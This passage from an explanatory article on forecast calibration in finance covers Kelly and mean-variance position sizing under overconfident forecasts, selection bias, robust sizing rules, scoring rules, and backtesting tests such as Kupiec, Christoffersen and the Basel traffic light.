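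This leaves very little room for error in stock forecasting, where advantages are small. Dehkordi and colleagues measured average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 21 to 36 percentage points in commercial language models, at least ten times the two-point advantage in the example.

Even a model that isn't overconfident on average can lose money for an investor who treats its noisy probabilities as exact. Aldous and Bruss also consider errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low, with an investor who skips any bet that looks unfavourable. When the true advantage is two points, errors with a standard deviation of two points cut expected growth by about three quarters, and a standard deviation of three points makes it negative.

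*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) shows that if the market charges no margin, the growth rate of a Kelly bettor's money equals the market's log loss minus the model's. At even odds, the market's log loss is 0.6931. The model that states 52% has a log loss of 0.6923, and the one that states 55% has a log loss of 0.6942. Subtracting each from 0.6931 gives the growth rates in the table.

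### Fractional Kelly

The usual protection is to stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading system for prediction markets that stakes a quarter because the probability is itself an estimate. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) reports that staking half is popular among gamblers.

In the example, half Kelly would cut the overconfident investor's stake from 10% to 5% and change the typical result over 250 bets from a 22% loss to a 21% gain. An investor whose probabilities were right would give up a quarter of the growth and have half the volatility. That is a small sacrifice for protection against overconfidence, which the investor can't rule out.

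The best fraction depends on how noisy the estimates are. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives it as

$$f^* = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

where $s^2$ measures how much true advantages vary across possible trades and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the error in estimating them. Half Kelly is right when the two are equal. Full Kelly has an expected growth of $\tfrac12(s^2-\tau^2)$, which is negative when the noise exceeds the signal.

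When full Kelly stakes are not too large, cutting them all by the same fraction only reduces growth. In simulated betting on races at Tokyo Racecourse, Metel started with wealth of 500 and ended with an average of 1,038 under full Kelly and 743 under half Kelly. A third method, which chose bets that would hold up under most plausible errors in the probabilities, ended with as much as 1,244. It bet on about half as many races as full Kelly and staked more on each, but 15% less in total. The simulation covered one racecourse and used a simple statistical model, but it suggests that choosing which bets to make can work better than shrinking them all. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) describes the harm from estimation error as an open issue for Kelly investors and proposes adding an option to the portfolio.

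Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, argue that Kelly stakes are sometimes too small. They consider a bet that almost always wins the amount staked but very rarely loses 100 times that amount. However rare the loss, the Kelly stake never exceeds 1% of wealth. If the loss has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 past results have only a 5% chance of including one, and a bettor who relies on those results and sees only wins would stake everything.

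For a stock investor, this seems a better argument for caution than against it. Over 1,000 such bets, there is a 63% chance of at least one loss, which would wipe out anyone who staked 1% or more of their capital. A network's training data from a calm market, like the record of a bettor who has only won, contains no such loss.

### Position size under the mean-variance rule

The mean-variance rule leads to almost the same arithmetic for stocks. The investor values a position $w$ at its expected excess return minus a penalty for variance:

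$$U(w) = w\mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}w^2\sigma^2$$

The best position is $\mu/(\gamma\sigma^2)$, which is 31% of wealth for the example stock from earlier, with an expected excess return of 1% a month, volatility of 8% and risk aversion $\gamma$ of 5. If the position is $k$ times the right one, utility is

$$U = \frac{\mu^2}{\gamma\sigma^2}\left(k - \frac{k^2}{2}\right)$$

A forecast that is $k$ times the true mean makes the position $k$ times as large as it should be. Understating volatility also makes the position too large, because the rule divides by volatility squared. If volatility is understated by 30%, the rule divides by 0.49 times the true variance, which roughly doubles the position.

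| $k$ | Position | Utility per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | +0.12% |
| 1 | 31% | +0.16% |
| 1.5 | 47% | +0.12% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 94% | −0.47% |
| 4 | 125% | −1.25% |

Each utility figure is the certain monthly return, above the safe rate, that the investor would accept in place of the position. At $k=2$, the position is worth the same to the investor as holding only the safe asset. The last row shows the forecaster who states a volatility of 4% instead of 8%.

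Errors of equal size on either side of $k=1$ reduce utility equally, as the rows for 0.5 and 1.5 show. Overconfidence is still more dangerous, because an underconfident investor can do no worse than hold nothing and miss a gain worth 0.16% a month, whereas utility falls without limit as $k$ rises. Understating volatility is also worse than overstating it. Overstating it by a factor of two gives $k=0.25$ and preserves 44% of the available utility, but understating it by the same factor gives $k=4$ and a loss eight times the available gain. The formula understates the harm from very large positions because it ignores the chance of losing everything. Hubáček and Šír similarly note that Kelly bettors who stake too little slow their growth, while those who stake too much can end in ruin.

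An investor can lose utility without losing money. At $k=2$ the position still has an expected excess return of 0.63% a month, but it carries too much risk for that return. The Kelly criterion is approximately the mean-variance rule with $\gamma=1$, so an investor with $\gamma=5$ holds only a fifth of the Kelly position. This investor's wealth would typically grow more slowly than the safe asset only beyond $k=10$. Overconfidence therefore exposes a cautious investor to unwanted volatility well before it reduces their wealth, while an aggressive investor starts losing wealth at a much lower $k$.

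The out-of-sample R-squared can reveal part of this problem. If every forecast is $k$ times the true mean, the R-squared is proportional to $2k-k^2$, so it also reaches zero at $k=2$. If the stocks have similar volatilities, a negative value therefore suggests that trading on the forecasts at face value would be worse than holding the safe asset. The R-squared does not measure errors in the volatility estimate.

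### Leverage, correlated positions and costs

Borrowing makes an oversized position harder to hold through a loss. If the example stock falls by 20%, the investor loses about 6% of their wealth with the correct 31% position and 25% with the 125% position. The lender may then demand repayment, forcing the investor to sell before the forecast has had time to prove correct.

Many positions that look reasonable one at a time can also be far too large together. Suppose an investor holds $N$ stocks with the same expected return and volatility, where each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, and sizes each as if it were independent of the others. The positions are then too large by a factor of

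$$k = 1 + (N-1)\rho$$

With eleven stocks, a correlation of only 0.1 gives $k=2$, which eliminates the utility, and a correlation of 0.5 gives $k=6$. So a network whose distributions are perfectly calibrated for each stock can still lead to a badly oversized portfolio, because those distributions don't describe how the stocks move together.

Trading costs rise with overconfidence too. A model whose probabilities jump between extremes makes the investor trade more, and large trades move prices against the trader. If the cost of moving the price grows with the square of the trade's size, a common assumption in trading models, doubling every trade quadruples that cost. In *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026), an uncalibrated model predicted extreme probabilities far more often than the outcomes justified, which led the portfolio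 optimiser to take large, expensive positions. Trading was about 20% lower with a calibrated version.

### Why the highest forecasts disappoint

Choosing among thousands of stocks by their forecasts adds another source of loss. An investor who buys the stocks with the highest forecasts selects for large positive model errors as well as high expected returns, so the forecasts for those stocks tend to be too high.

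Suppose the true expected excess returns have a standard deviation of 0.5% around zero, and each forecast adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1%. If both are normally distributed, the average true return among stocks with a forecast of $x$ is

$$E[\mu \mid x] = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\,x = \frac{0.25}{0.25+1}\,x = 0.2x$$

A stock with a forecast of 2% therefore has an expected return of only 0.4%, and the other 1.6 points are error. Shrinking the forecast this way is equivalent to fractional Kelly, with the same formula for the fraction. An investor who treats the 2% as the expected return takes a position five times the right size. With volatility of 8% and risk aversion of 5, that position lowers utility by 0.375% a month, whereas the right one would raise it by 0.025%.

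This happens even though the model's forecasts are not too high in general. Aldous and Bruss distinguish unbiased forecasts, which are right on average across all stocks with the same true return, from calibrated forecasts, which are right on average across all stocks with the same forecast. The two properties are nearly the same when errors are small. In the example, the typical error is twice the spread of the true returns, so the forecasts are unbiased but exaggerate fivefold.

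The ranking is still useful. The top tenth of stocks would have an average forecast of about 2.0% and an average true return of about 0.4%. A portfolio that bought them and sold the bottom tenth short would earn about 0.8% a month before costs. A model can therefore do well in a decile sort even when its forecasts are dangerous to use for sizing positions.

In one of Aldous and Bruss's auction models, many bidders each offer what they think an item is worth to them. The winner is usually someone who overestimated that value, and loses exactly the amount of the overestimate. Something similar happened when language models bet on horse races in *JockeyBench* (2026). The bets selected by one model's Kelly rule had an average stated chance of winning of 16.8%, but only 5.2% of them won.

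A network trained to minimise squared error should in principle shrink its own forecasts, but overfitting undoes this by adding noise to them. It is hard to know whether forecasts are already calibrated, but Li points out that if they are, an investor should take the full position, because reducing it would shrink the forecasts twice.

Real errors are also less independent than in the example. Liao and colleagues' theorem implies that stocks with similar exposures to common factors have similar forecast errors. The top decile may therefore be full of stocks whose forecasts are too high for the same reason, and diversifying among them barely reduces the error.

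Finance researchers knew about estimation error long before neural networks. Liao and colleagues trace the concern to Klein and Bawa (1976) and Michaud (1989), and note that estimation errors can often dominate portfolio decisions. They cite DeMiguel and co-authors (2009) on the resulting doubts about whether portfolio theory is useful in practice, and Kan and Zhou (2007) as one attempt at a remedy.

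A short calculation shows why those doubts arose. Suppose an investor knows a stock's volatility and sizes the position by its average return over the past $T$ months. The expected utility is

$$E[U] = \frac{1}{2\gamma}\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

With 240 months of data on the example stock, an investor loses 27% of the utility available to someone who knew the true mean, because of estimation error. For a stock with an expected return of 0.5% instead of 1%, the loss exceeds 100%, so on average the investor would do better to hold only the safe asset, even with 20 years of data.

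Chopra and Ziemba found that uncertainty about mean returns affects portfolios much more than uncertainty about variances. Understating volatility by 30% doubles a position, but volatility is much easier to estimate than the mean. With 240 months of normally distributed returns, the standard error for volatility is about 5% of its value, compared with 52% for the example stock's mean. An overfitted network that predicts its own volatilities could lose this accuracy.

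### Subtracting the uncertainty

Shrinkage multiplies every forecast by the same fraction. Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007) took a different approach, which Liao and colleagues extended to neural networks. Their investor assumes that the true expected return could lie anywhere in a confidence interval, from $\hat\mu-q$ to $\hat\mu+q$, and chooses the position with the best worst case:

$$\max_w\ \min_{|\mu-\hat\mu|\le q}\ \left(w\mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}w^2\sigma^2\right)$$

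For an investor who buys the stock, the worst case is the bottom of the interval. For one who sells it short, it is the top. Either way the worst case lowers the expected profit by $q$ times the size of the position, so the problem becomes

$$\max_w\ \left(w\hat\mu - q|w| - \frac{\gamma}{2}w^2\sigma^2\right)$$

The solution is the rule introduced earlier, which moves the forecast towards zero by $q$ before sizing the position. When the interval includes zero, every position loses money in its worst case, so the investor holds nothing.

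For the example stock, a half-width of 0.6% (roughly a 75% interval from 20 years of data) reduces the position from 0.31 to 0.125:

$$w = \frac{0.01-0.006}{5\times 0.0064} = 0.125$$

Liao and colleagues prove that, with many stocks, the same investor solves an ordinary mean-variance problem with an added penalty of $q_i|w_i|$ for each stock. This is a form of the lasso, a standard statistical method that sets small coefficients to zero. Researchers had already added such penalties to improve portfolio performance. The result gives an economic reason for them and ties the size of each penalty to the uncertainty of the forecast.

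The rule doesn't fully correct for selection, though. It subtracts the same amount from every forecast with the same uncertainty, so it cuts the largest positions by the smallest proportion. In the shrinkage example, where the standard error is 1%, a 50% interval has a half-width of 0.67%. The rule would reduce the 2% forecast to 1.33%, which is still more than three times its true value. A 95% interval would reduce it to 0.04%, which is far too low. But the same interval would reduce a 4% forecast only to 2.04%, when the true value is 0.8%.

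Subtraction makes more sense if most stocks have expected excess returns close to zero and a few have large ones. Liao and colleagues cite evidence from Bessembinder (2018) that about 5% of stocks account for the whole US equity premium, the amount by which shares have outperformed safe assets. But this evidence concerns realized returns, and a few big winners would emerge by chance even if all stocks had the same expected return.

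The rule also depends on an accurate interval. An interval computed as if thousands of stock-months were independent would make $q$ close to zero and restore nearly the full position. Because $q$ covers only the expected return, understating volatility by 30% would still about double the position, from 0.125 to 0.255.

Liao and colleagues offer a second method for managers who can't sell short. For each stock, the manager tests whether the expected return is above zero, then sorts the p-values (the chance of a result at least this strong if the true expected return were zero) from lowest to highest. The manager buys the first $K$ stocks, where $K$ is the last position in the list with a p-value of at most $\alpha K/R$. Here $R$ is the number of stocks and $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of mistakes among the purchases. With 1,000 stocks and $\alpha$ of 5%, buying ten stocks requires the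 tenth p-value to be no higher than 0.0005. This limits the share of purchases with no positive expected return, but the forecasts for the stocks that pass are still likely to be too high.

### How an inaccurate model can still make money

Hubáček and Šír argue that, contrary to a common belief, a trading model can make a profit without being more accurate than the market. In one of their examples, an outcome has a true probability of 60%, the market price implies 50%, and a model's estimate is 90%. The model is much less accurate than the market, but it correctly indicates that the price is too low. A small bet has an expected return of 20%, and the model's forecast of an 80% return doesn't change that.

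The trader has an easier task than the market, because the trader only has to decide whether to buy or sell at the price the market has set. If the true value, the price and the model's estimate are three independent random draws from the same distribution, a trader who follows the model chooses correctly two thirds of the time. The model's errors have to differ from the market's, because a model that makes the same errors never finds a mispriced asset, however accurate it is.

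Hubáček and Šír say that the argument holds only for small stakes. In the example, a trader who ignores the stated confidence and keeps stakes small would profit from the forecast. A trader who uses the stated 90% to set a Kelly bet would stake 80% of their wealth when the right stake is 20%. Log growth would then be −0.29 per bet, a typical loss of about a quarter of the trader's wealth each time.

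Another of their examples shows how fractional Kelly helps. Two outcomes are equally likely, but market prices imply probabilities of 30% and 70%, and the model assigns 70% and 30%. Because the model and the market are equally wrong, full Kelly produces no growth, but half Kelly grows wealth by about 9% per bet.

Hubáček and Šír tested the idea on basketball, not stocks. They trained a neural network to predict NBA games, with an extra term in the loss that rewarded predictions that differed from the bookmaker's, and bet on nine seasons of games. The networks were less accurate than the bookmakers, who picked about 69% of winners. Betting equal amounts, the strategy their theory was derived for, lost money at every setting of the extra term, although the term reduced the losses. When they sized the bets to maximise the Sharpe ratio, the average profit rose from 0.4% without the term to 1.7%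 at the best setting, where the network picked 67% of winners, but the strongest setting lost money.

A less accurate model made a profit, but only with risk-adjusted stakes. Those stakes depended on the model's own probabilities, but the strategy divided a fixed budget among the bets, so general overconfidence could not increase the total amount at risk.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, put the argument into a formula. They consider a trader who follows a staking rule matched to a proper scoring rule, which is a score for probability forecasts that is best in expectation for a forecaster who reports its true belief. The expected profit is

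$$\text{profit} = \text{score gap} + \text{divergence} - \text{liquidity loss}$$

The score gap is how much better the model scores than the market, the divergence is how far the two disagree, and the liquidity loss is the cost of moving the price. For the squared-error score, the matching stake is proportional to the disagreement. In the 60% example, the score gap is −0.16 and the divergence is 0.32, so the expected profit before liquidity costs is their sum, 0.16, even though the model scores worse than the market. The matching position puts 0.8 at risk, which gives the same 20% return as before.

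They also give a case in which a forecaster has a lower squared error than the market but loses money with Kelly betting. The most likely of three outcomes has a true probability of 80%, but the market gives it 10% and the forecaster gives it 4%. The forecaster's squared error is lower because the market gives 80% to an outcome with a true probability of 10%, while the forecaster gives that outcome 64%. With Kelly stakes, the forecaster's expected loss is 28% of wealth. This is consistent with Hubáček and Šír's result, because Kelly betting favors forecasts with a lower log loss, and giving 4% to such a likely outcome greatly increases the forecaster's log loss. Whether accuracy produces a profit therefore depends on whether the score matches the way the trader sizes bets.

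An equally weighted decile portfolio of stocks is close to the small, equal stakes in Hubáček and Šír's argument, which helps explain how a network with exaggerated forecasts can make money in the stock market. But their condition may be harder to meet for stocks than it looks. If the largest errors in a network's forecasts come from the factor surprises of its training period, other investors who learned from the same years have probably made similar errors, and prices already reflect their trades.

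## Tests that reveal miscalibration

Suppose two classifiers forecast whether a stock will rise or fall. They make the same calls and are right 52% of the time, but one always states 52% confidence and the other always states 90%. To tell them apart, an investor has to use scores that take the stated probabilities into account, such as log loss or the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower values are better for both scores.

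| | States 52% | States 90% | Always states 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.692 | 1.160 | 0.693 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.250 |

The classifier that assigns 90% probabilities predicts better than chance, but its probabilities are much worse than a forecast of 50% for every stock.

### What the usual metrics leave out

Most metrics in stock-forecasting papers don't depend on stated confidence. The hit rate measures only how often the direction was right. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the forecasts, so multiplying every forecast by ten leaves it unchanged. Squared error and R-squared don't change when the forecast volatility is too low.

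A backtested Sharpe ratio has the same problem, although it seems closer to what an investor cares about. Multiplying every position by four multiplies both the mean excess return and its standard deviation by four, so the ratio stays the same. For the example stock, the right position of 31% of wealth and the oversized one of 125% both have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.43. A strategy can therefore have an excellent Sharpe ratio and still be dangerous at the position sizes implied by its confidence estimates.

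### Checking the probability of a rise

A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with what happened. The user sorts past forecasts into bins by stated probability (50–55%, 55–60% and so on), then plots the share of events that occurred in each bin against the average probability stated there. The points for a calibrated forecaster lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts:

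$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|o_b - p_b\bigr|$$

Here, $n_b$ of the $n$ forecasts fall in bin $b$, $p_b$ is their average stated probability, and $o_b$ is the share of the forecast events in that bin that occurred. With enough forecasts, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 for the classifier that states 52% and 0.38 for the one that states 90%.

A forecaster who gives every stock the same base-rate probability, like the one who copied the market's history, gets an ECE of zero. The ECE is also misleading in small samples because it counts random noise as miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 1,000 independent forecasts near 50%, spread evenly over ten bins, the ECE will be about 0.04. That is twice the two-point advantage in the example, so an ECE of 0.04 on a sample of this size is no evidence of overconfidence. A sensible benchmark is the ECE a calibrated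 forecaster would get on the same number of simulated outcomes.

The Brier score can expose the forecaster who always states the base rate, because it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(p_b - o_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(o_b - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $\bar o$ is the overall share of events that occurred. (The split is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal.) Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate stocks that rise from stocks that fall. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

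If stocks rise half the time, the parts for the three forecasters in the table are:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 52% | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.2496 |
| States 90% | 0.1444 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.3940 |
| Always states 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |

The two classifiers make the same calls, so they have the same resolution and differ only in calibration. A real advantage of two percentage points over a coin toss may be profitable, but it improves the Brier score by only 0.0004.

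### Scoring a whole distribution

Log loss extends to predictive distributions as the log score, $-\ln f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast density and $y$ is the return that occurred. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, instead compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step from 0 to 1 at the actual return:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf 1\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

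For a point forecast this is just the absolute error. If the forecaster supplies only an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the return with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width:

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

For a 95% interval, each percentage point by which the return misses the interval costs as much as 40 points of width.

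The next table gives the expected scores for the example stock when the forecaster states the correct mean and a volatility of 4%, 8% or 16%. Returns are normally distributed with a true volatility of 8%. The log scores omit a constant and match the variance head's losses. The last column gives the monthly utility under the mean-variance rule.

| Stated volatility | Log score | CRPS | 95% interval score | Utility |
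|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.39 | 4.88 | 71.1 | −1.25% |
| 8% | 2.58 | 4.51 | 37.4 | +0.16% |
| 16% | 2.90 | 5.25 | 62.7 | +0.07% |

All three are proper scoring rules, so the true volatility gets the best expected score under each, but they rank the two wrong forecasts differently. The overconfident forecast has a better CRPS than the underconfident one, but it lowers the investor's utility, while the underconfident one still raises it. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) argues more generally that no ranking of two incorrect distributions suits every user, although the true distribution is best for all of them. For an investor who sizes positions by stated volatility, the CRPS alone seems a poor guide.

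The log score has a different weakness. It is so sensitive to single events that one crash can decide which of two models looks better. If the stock returns 30 points less than the forecast, that month adds 29.5 to the total of the forecaster who states 4%, nearly as much as nine average months.

None of these scores measures calibration alone, since sharper or more accurate forecasts also improve them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead, using forecasts of glucose readings. ARIMA, a classical statistical model, looked like the best calibrated method when scored with a quantile-based substitute for the CRPS, but not when calibration was measured directly. The quantile score mostly reflected the accuracy of the point forecasts.

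### The probability integral transform

Diebold and colleagues proposed a test that uses the whole distribution and also helps to diagnose what is wrong with it. For each period the user calculates

$$z_t = F_t(y_t)$$

which is the probability that the forecast gave to a return no higher than the actual one. This is the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the one-step forecasts are right, the values of $z_t$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

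Overconfidence gives the histogram a U shape, because too many returns land in the tails of the forecasts. For the forecaster who states 4% instead of 8%, about 26% of the values fall in the lowest tenth of the range and another 26% in the highest. A hump in the middle suggests underconfidence, and a slope suggests that the point forecasts are too high or too low. Diebold and colleagues preferred such plots to a single formal test because a rejection usually doesn't show what went wrong.

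A flat histogram can hide miscalibration, so users also have to check the order of the $z_t$ values. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 returns with volatility clustering, estimated their overall distribution from the first 4,000, and used that distribution as the forecast for every later period. The histogram was almost perfect, yet the forecasts were too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. Correlation over time in the squared distance of $z_t$ from its mean revealed the problem. In turbulent periods, $z_t$ tends to fall near 0 or 1 for several days in a row.

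### Coverage and width

The easiest test to explain to an investor compares the coverage of the intervals with the stated level. Adler and colleagues average the difference over several confidence levels $s$:

$$\text{CCE} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\bigl(s - \text{coverage}_s\bigr)$$

A positive centred calibration error (CCE) means that too many returns fall outside the intervals. For the forecaster who states 4%, the CCE is 0.22, calculated at levels of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The CCE is best read alongside the average width of the intervals, because intervals with good coverage can still be wide.

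Because the CCE is signed, errors at different confidence levels can cancel. Suppose returns have fat tails (a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom), and a forecaster uses a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation. The 50% interval will contain about 58% of returns, so it is too wide. The 99% interval will contain only 97.9%, so about twice as many returns will fall outside it as forecast. Average coverage can therefore look good despite errors in the tails, which matter most to a leveraged investor.

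Errors can also cancel over time. If volatility is 4% in three quarters of months and 12% in the rest, a fixed interval of ±15.4% around the mean contains 95% of returns overall, but only 80% in the turbulent months. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised testing only average coverage for this reason, and built a framework for testing whether coverage is correct given the information available when the forecaster issued the intervals.

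*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate distributions for each day, even perfect ones, cannot determine the probability of a given cumulative loss over five days. That probability also depends on how the daily returns move together. With normal returns, a mean of zero and a daily volatility of 2%, the chance of losing more than 5% over five days is 13% if the days are independent and 20% if every pair of days has a correlation of 0.2. A risk manager who needs a weekly figure should therefore test weekly losses directly, or test a model that generates whole price paths.

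### Value-at-Risk

Banks have long had to test their confidence in large losses. They do it with Value-at-Risk, or VaR, a loss threshold that should be exceeded only with a stated small probability. If a 1% daily VaR is accurate, losses exceed it on about 1% of days, or 2.5 times in 250 trading days. Kupiec's test, which dates from 1995, compares the observed rate of exceedances with the stated one. For $x$ exceedances in $T$ days and a stated probability $p$, the likelihood ratio is

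$$LR_{uc} = 2\ln\frac{(1-\hat p)^{T-x}\,\hat p^{\,x}}{(1-p)^{T-x}\,p^{\,x}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{x}{T}$$

With seven exceedances in 250 days, $\hat p$ is 2.8%, and the calculation is

$$LR_{uc} = 2\left[7\ln\frac{0.028}{0.01} + 243\ln\frac{0.972}{0.99}\right] = 2\,(7.21 - 4.46) \approx 5.5$$

This is above 3.84, the 5% critical value, so the test rejects the model. Six exceedances would give 3.6, and the model would pass.

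A backtest on one year of data often misses a miscalibrated model. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) cites Kupiec's finding that if a bank reports its 3% VaR as its 1% VaR, a test detects the error only 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% of the time with two. If returns are normal, such a bank understates its volatility by about 19%. An investor who used the same understated volatility in the mean-variance rule would hold positions about 1.5 times too large, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of passing the one-year test.

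The test also counts exceedances without regard to their timing. Christoffersen's independence test adds this by comparing two rates: $\pi_{01}$, the share of ordinary days that were followed by an exceedance, and $\pi_{11}$, the share of exceedance days that were followed by another. With $n_{ij}$ for the number of days in state $i$ followed by a day in state $j$ (1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise), the statistic is

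$$LR_{ind} = 2\ln\frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{n_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\pi^{n_{01}+n_{11}}}$$

where $\pi$ is the overall rate of exceedances. The sum of the two statistics gives a joint test, with a critical value of 5.99.

Suppose a model has four exceedances in 250 days, on four consecutive days in the middle of the year. Kupiec's statistic is 0.8, so the count looks fine. Christoffersen's independence statistic is 23.5, far above its critical value of 3.84, because the model failed to raise its estimate of risk when the turbulence began. Campbell argues that such a streak may be a worse sign than a larger number of losses spread over time, since a firm has no chance to recover in between. But Christoffersen's statistic compares only consecutive days, so it can miss exceedances that cluster with a few days between them.

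Adding the second statistic can also make the joint test less sensitive to a wrong count. If the seven exceedances in the first example were all isolated, the independence statistic would be 0.4 and the total 5.9, just short of rejection. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) reports simulations in which both tests often failed to reject faulty models. One of these models took its 1% VaR from the worst of the previous 500 returns, a common method that reacts slowly to changes in volatility. With 250 days of data, the coverage test rejected it 23% of the time and the joint test 33%. Both tests treat a loss just beyond the VaR the same as one ten times as large, so Lopez also proposed a score that adds the square of the excess loss to each exceedance.

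### The Basel traffic light

International bank rules test a model by counting the days, out of the previous 250 trading days, on which the bank's loss exceeded its 1% one-day VaR. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* uses this count to assign the model to one of three zones, which affects a multiplier that sets how much capital the bank must hold. The probabilities below come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* and assume that days are independent.

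| Zone | Exceedances | Multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | If it is 3% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

Seven exceedances put a bank in the amber zone and raise the multiplier to 1.83. An accurate model would have seven or more only 1.4% of the time. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off gives a low chance of both rejecting an accurate model and accepting an inaccurate one. Rejecting every model with seven or more exceedances would still accept 37.5% of models whose true exceedance rate is 3%.

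A model with a true exception rate of 5% understates volatility by about 30%, which doubles a mean-variance position. The traffic-light test would put such a model in the red zone about four times in five, so it is reasonably good at catching errors large enough to eliminate an investor's utility.

Banks also have to count exceedances in two ways and use the larger count. The first count uses the actual profit or loss. The second uses the profit or loss the bank would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions, which removes the effect of trading during the day. A fund testing a neural network could sensibly do the same, because a trader who cuts losses quickly can make a poor risk forecast look accurate.

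### Keeping the future out of the test

All these tests assume that the forecaster had only the information available at the time. This assumption is easy to violate with market data. A random split, for example, puts days from the same crash in both the training and the test data. The basic precaution is to split the data by date, with the training data first, then any recalibration data, then the test data.

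*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested general-purpose forecasting networks on data from many fields. A standard recalibration method reduced the average calibration error by 67% when it was fitted to windows from random dates, but by only 37% when it was fitted to windows from the past. The second figure is the relevant one for investors, because they can only recalibrate on past data.

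Splitting the data by date doesn't help if the earlier records contain later information. A company's first quarter ends in March, but it may not publish its results until late April, and it may correct them a year later. A database that stores the corrected figures under March gives the model information that no investor had at the time. Zhao and colleagues note that even an authentic filing cannot support a historical decision if the company released or restated it afterwards. Databases that omit companies that later failed have a similar flaw, which removes many of the largest losses from the test. The remedy is point-in-time data, which record what was available on each date.

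Pretrained models add a problem that a careful database can't fix. The training data of a language model trained on text from 2025 may include reports of how a stock reacted to its earnings in 2023. If the model then forecasts that reaction with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, it looks accurate and calibrated even though it is only reproducing the answer from its training data. On new events, it may stay just as confident but lose its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues warn that memorised future information can contaminate retrospective tests in this way. Networks pretrained on numerical series have the same weakness. Adler and colleagues tested five of them on six data sets and found that two of the five had been trained on one of those data sets. The safest test uses only events after the end of the model's training data, but this leaves a much shorter sample.

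### Overlap and clustering

Many models forecast returns over 20 trading days but issue a new forecast every day. Consecutive forecasts then share 19 of their 20 days, so a year of 250 forecasts contains only about 12 non-overlapping outcomes. A single bad week affects more than 20 forecasts. An analyst who treats the forecasts as independent will too often reject a good model or credit a useless one with skill. Christoffersen's test would almost certainly reject even a perfect forecaster, because the overlap makes exceedances cluster. The simplest solution is to keep only every twentieth forecast. Another is to use standard errors that allow for correlation between nearby dates. The training data also need to end at least 20 days before the test begins, because the last training returns would otherwise include part of the test period.

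Stocks in the same month cause a similar problem. If the results of any two forecasts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts in a month are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, 500 stocks count as only 19, and no number of stocks could count as more than 20. An analyst can allow for this by calculating the calibration error separately for each month and using the variation between months, or by resampling whole months in a bootstrap.

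### Checking groups as well as the average

A model can pass every test on average but fail in the conditions where an investor most needs it. Analysts should therefore repeat the tests separately by period, volatility and stated confidence. In the study of general-purpose forecasting networks, one network that predicted traffic speeds looked well calibrated by standard measures. But when it predicted congestion, 29% of actual speeds were above its 90% quantile, instead of 10%. The average didn't show this because errors in the opposite direction elsewhere offset it.

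Pooling across forecast horizons hid errors too. When *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measured calibration error separately for each step ahead, the average over all the networks and data sets was 40% larger than when it pooled the steps. The paper proves that applying the same correction to every horizon cannot remove such differences, because it moves the coverage at all of them in the same direction. For example, a model that is overconfident about next week and underconfident about next quarter needs a separate correction for each.

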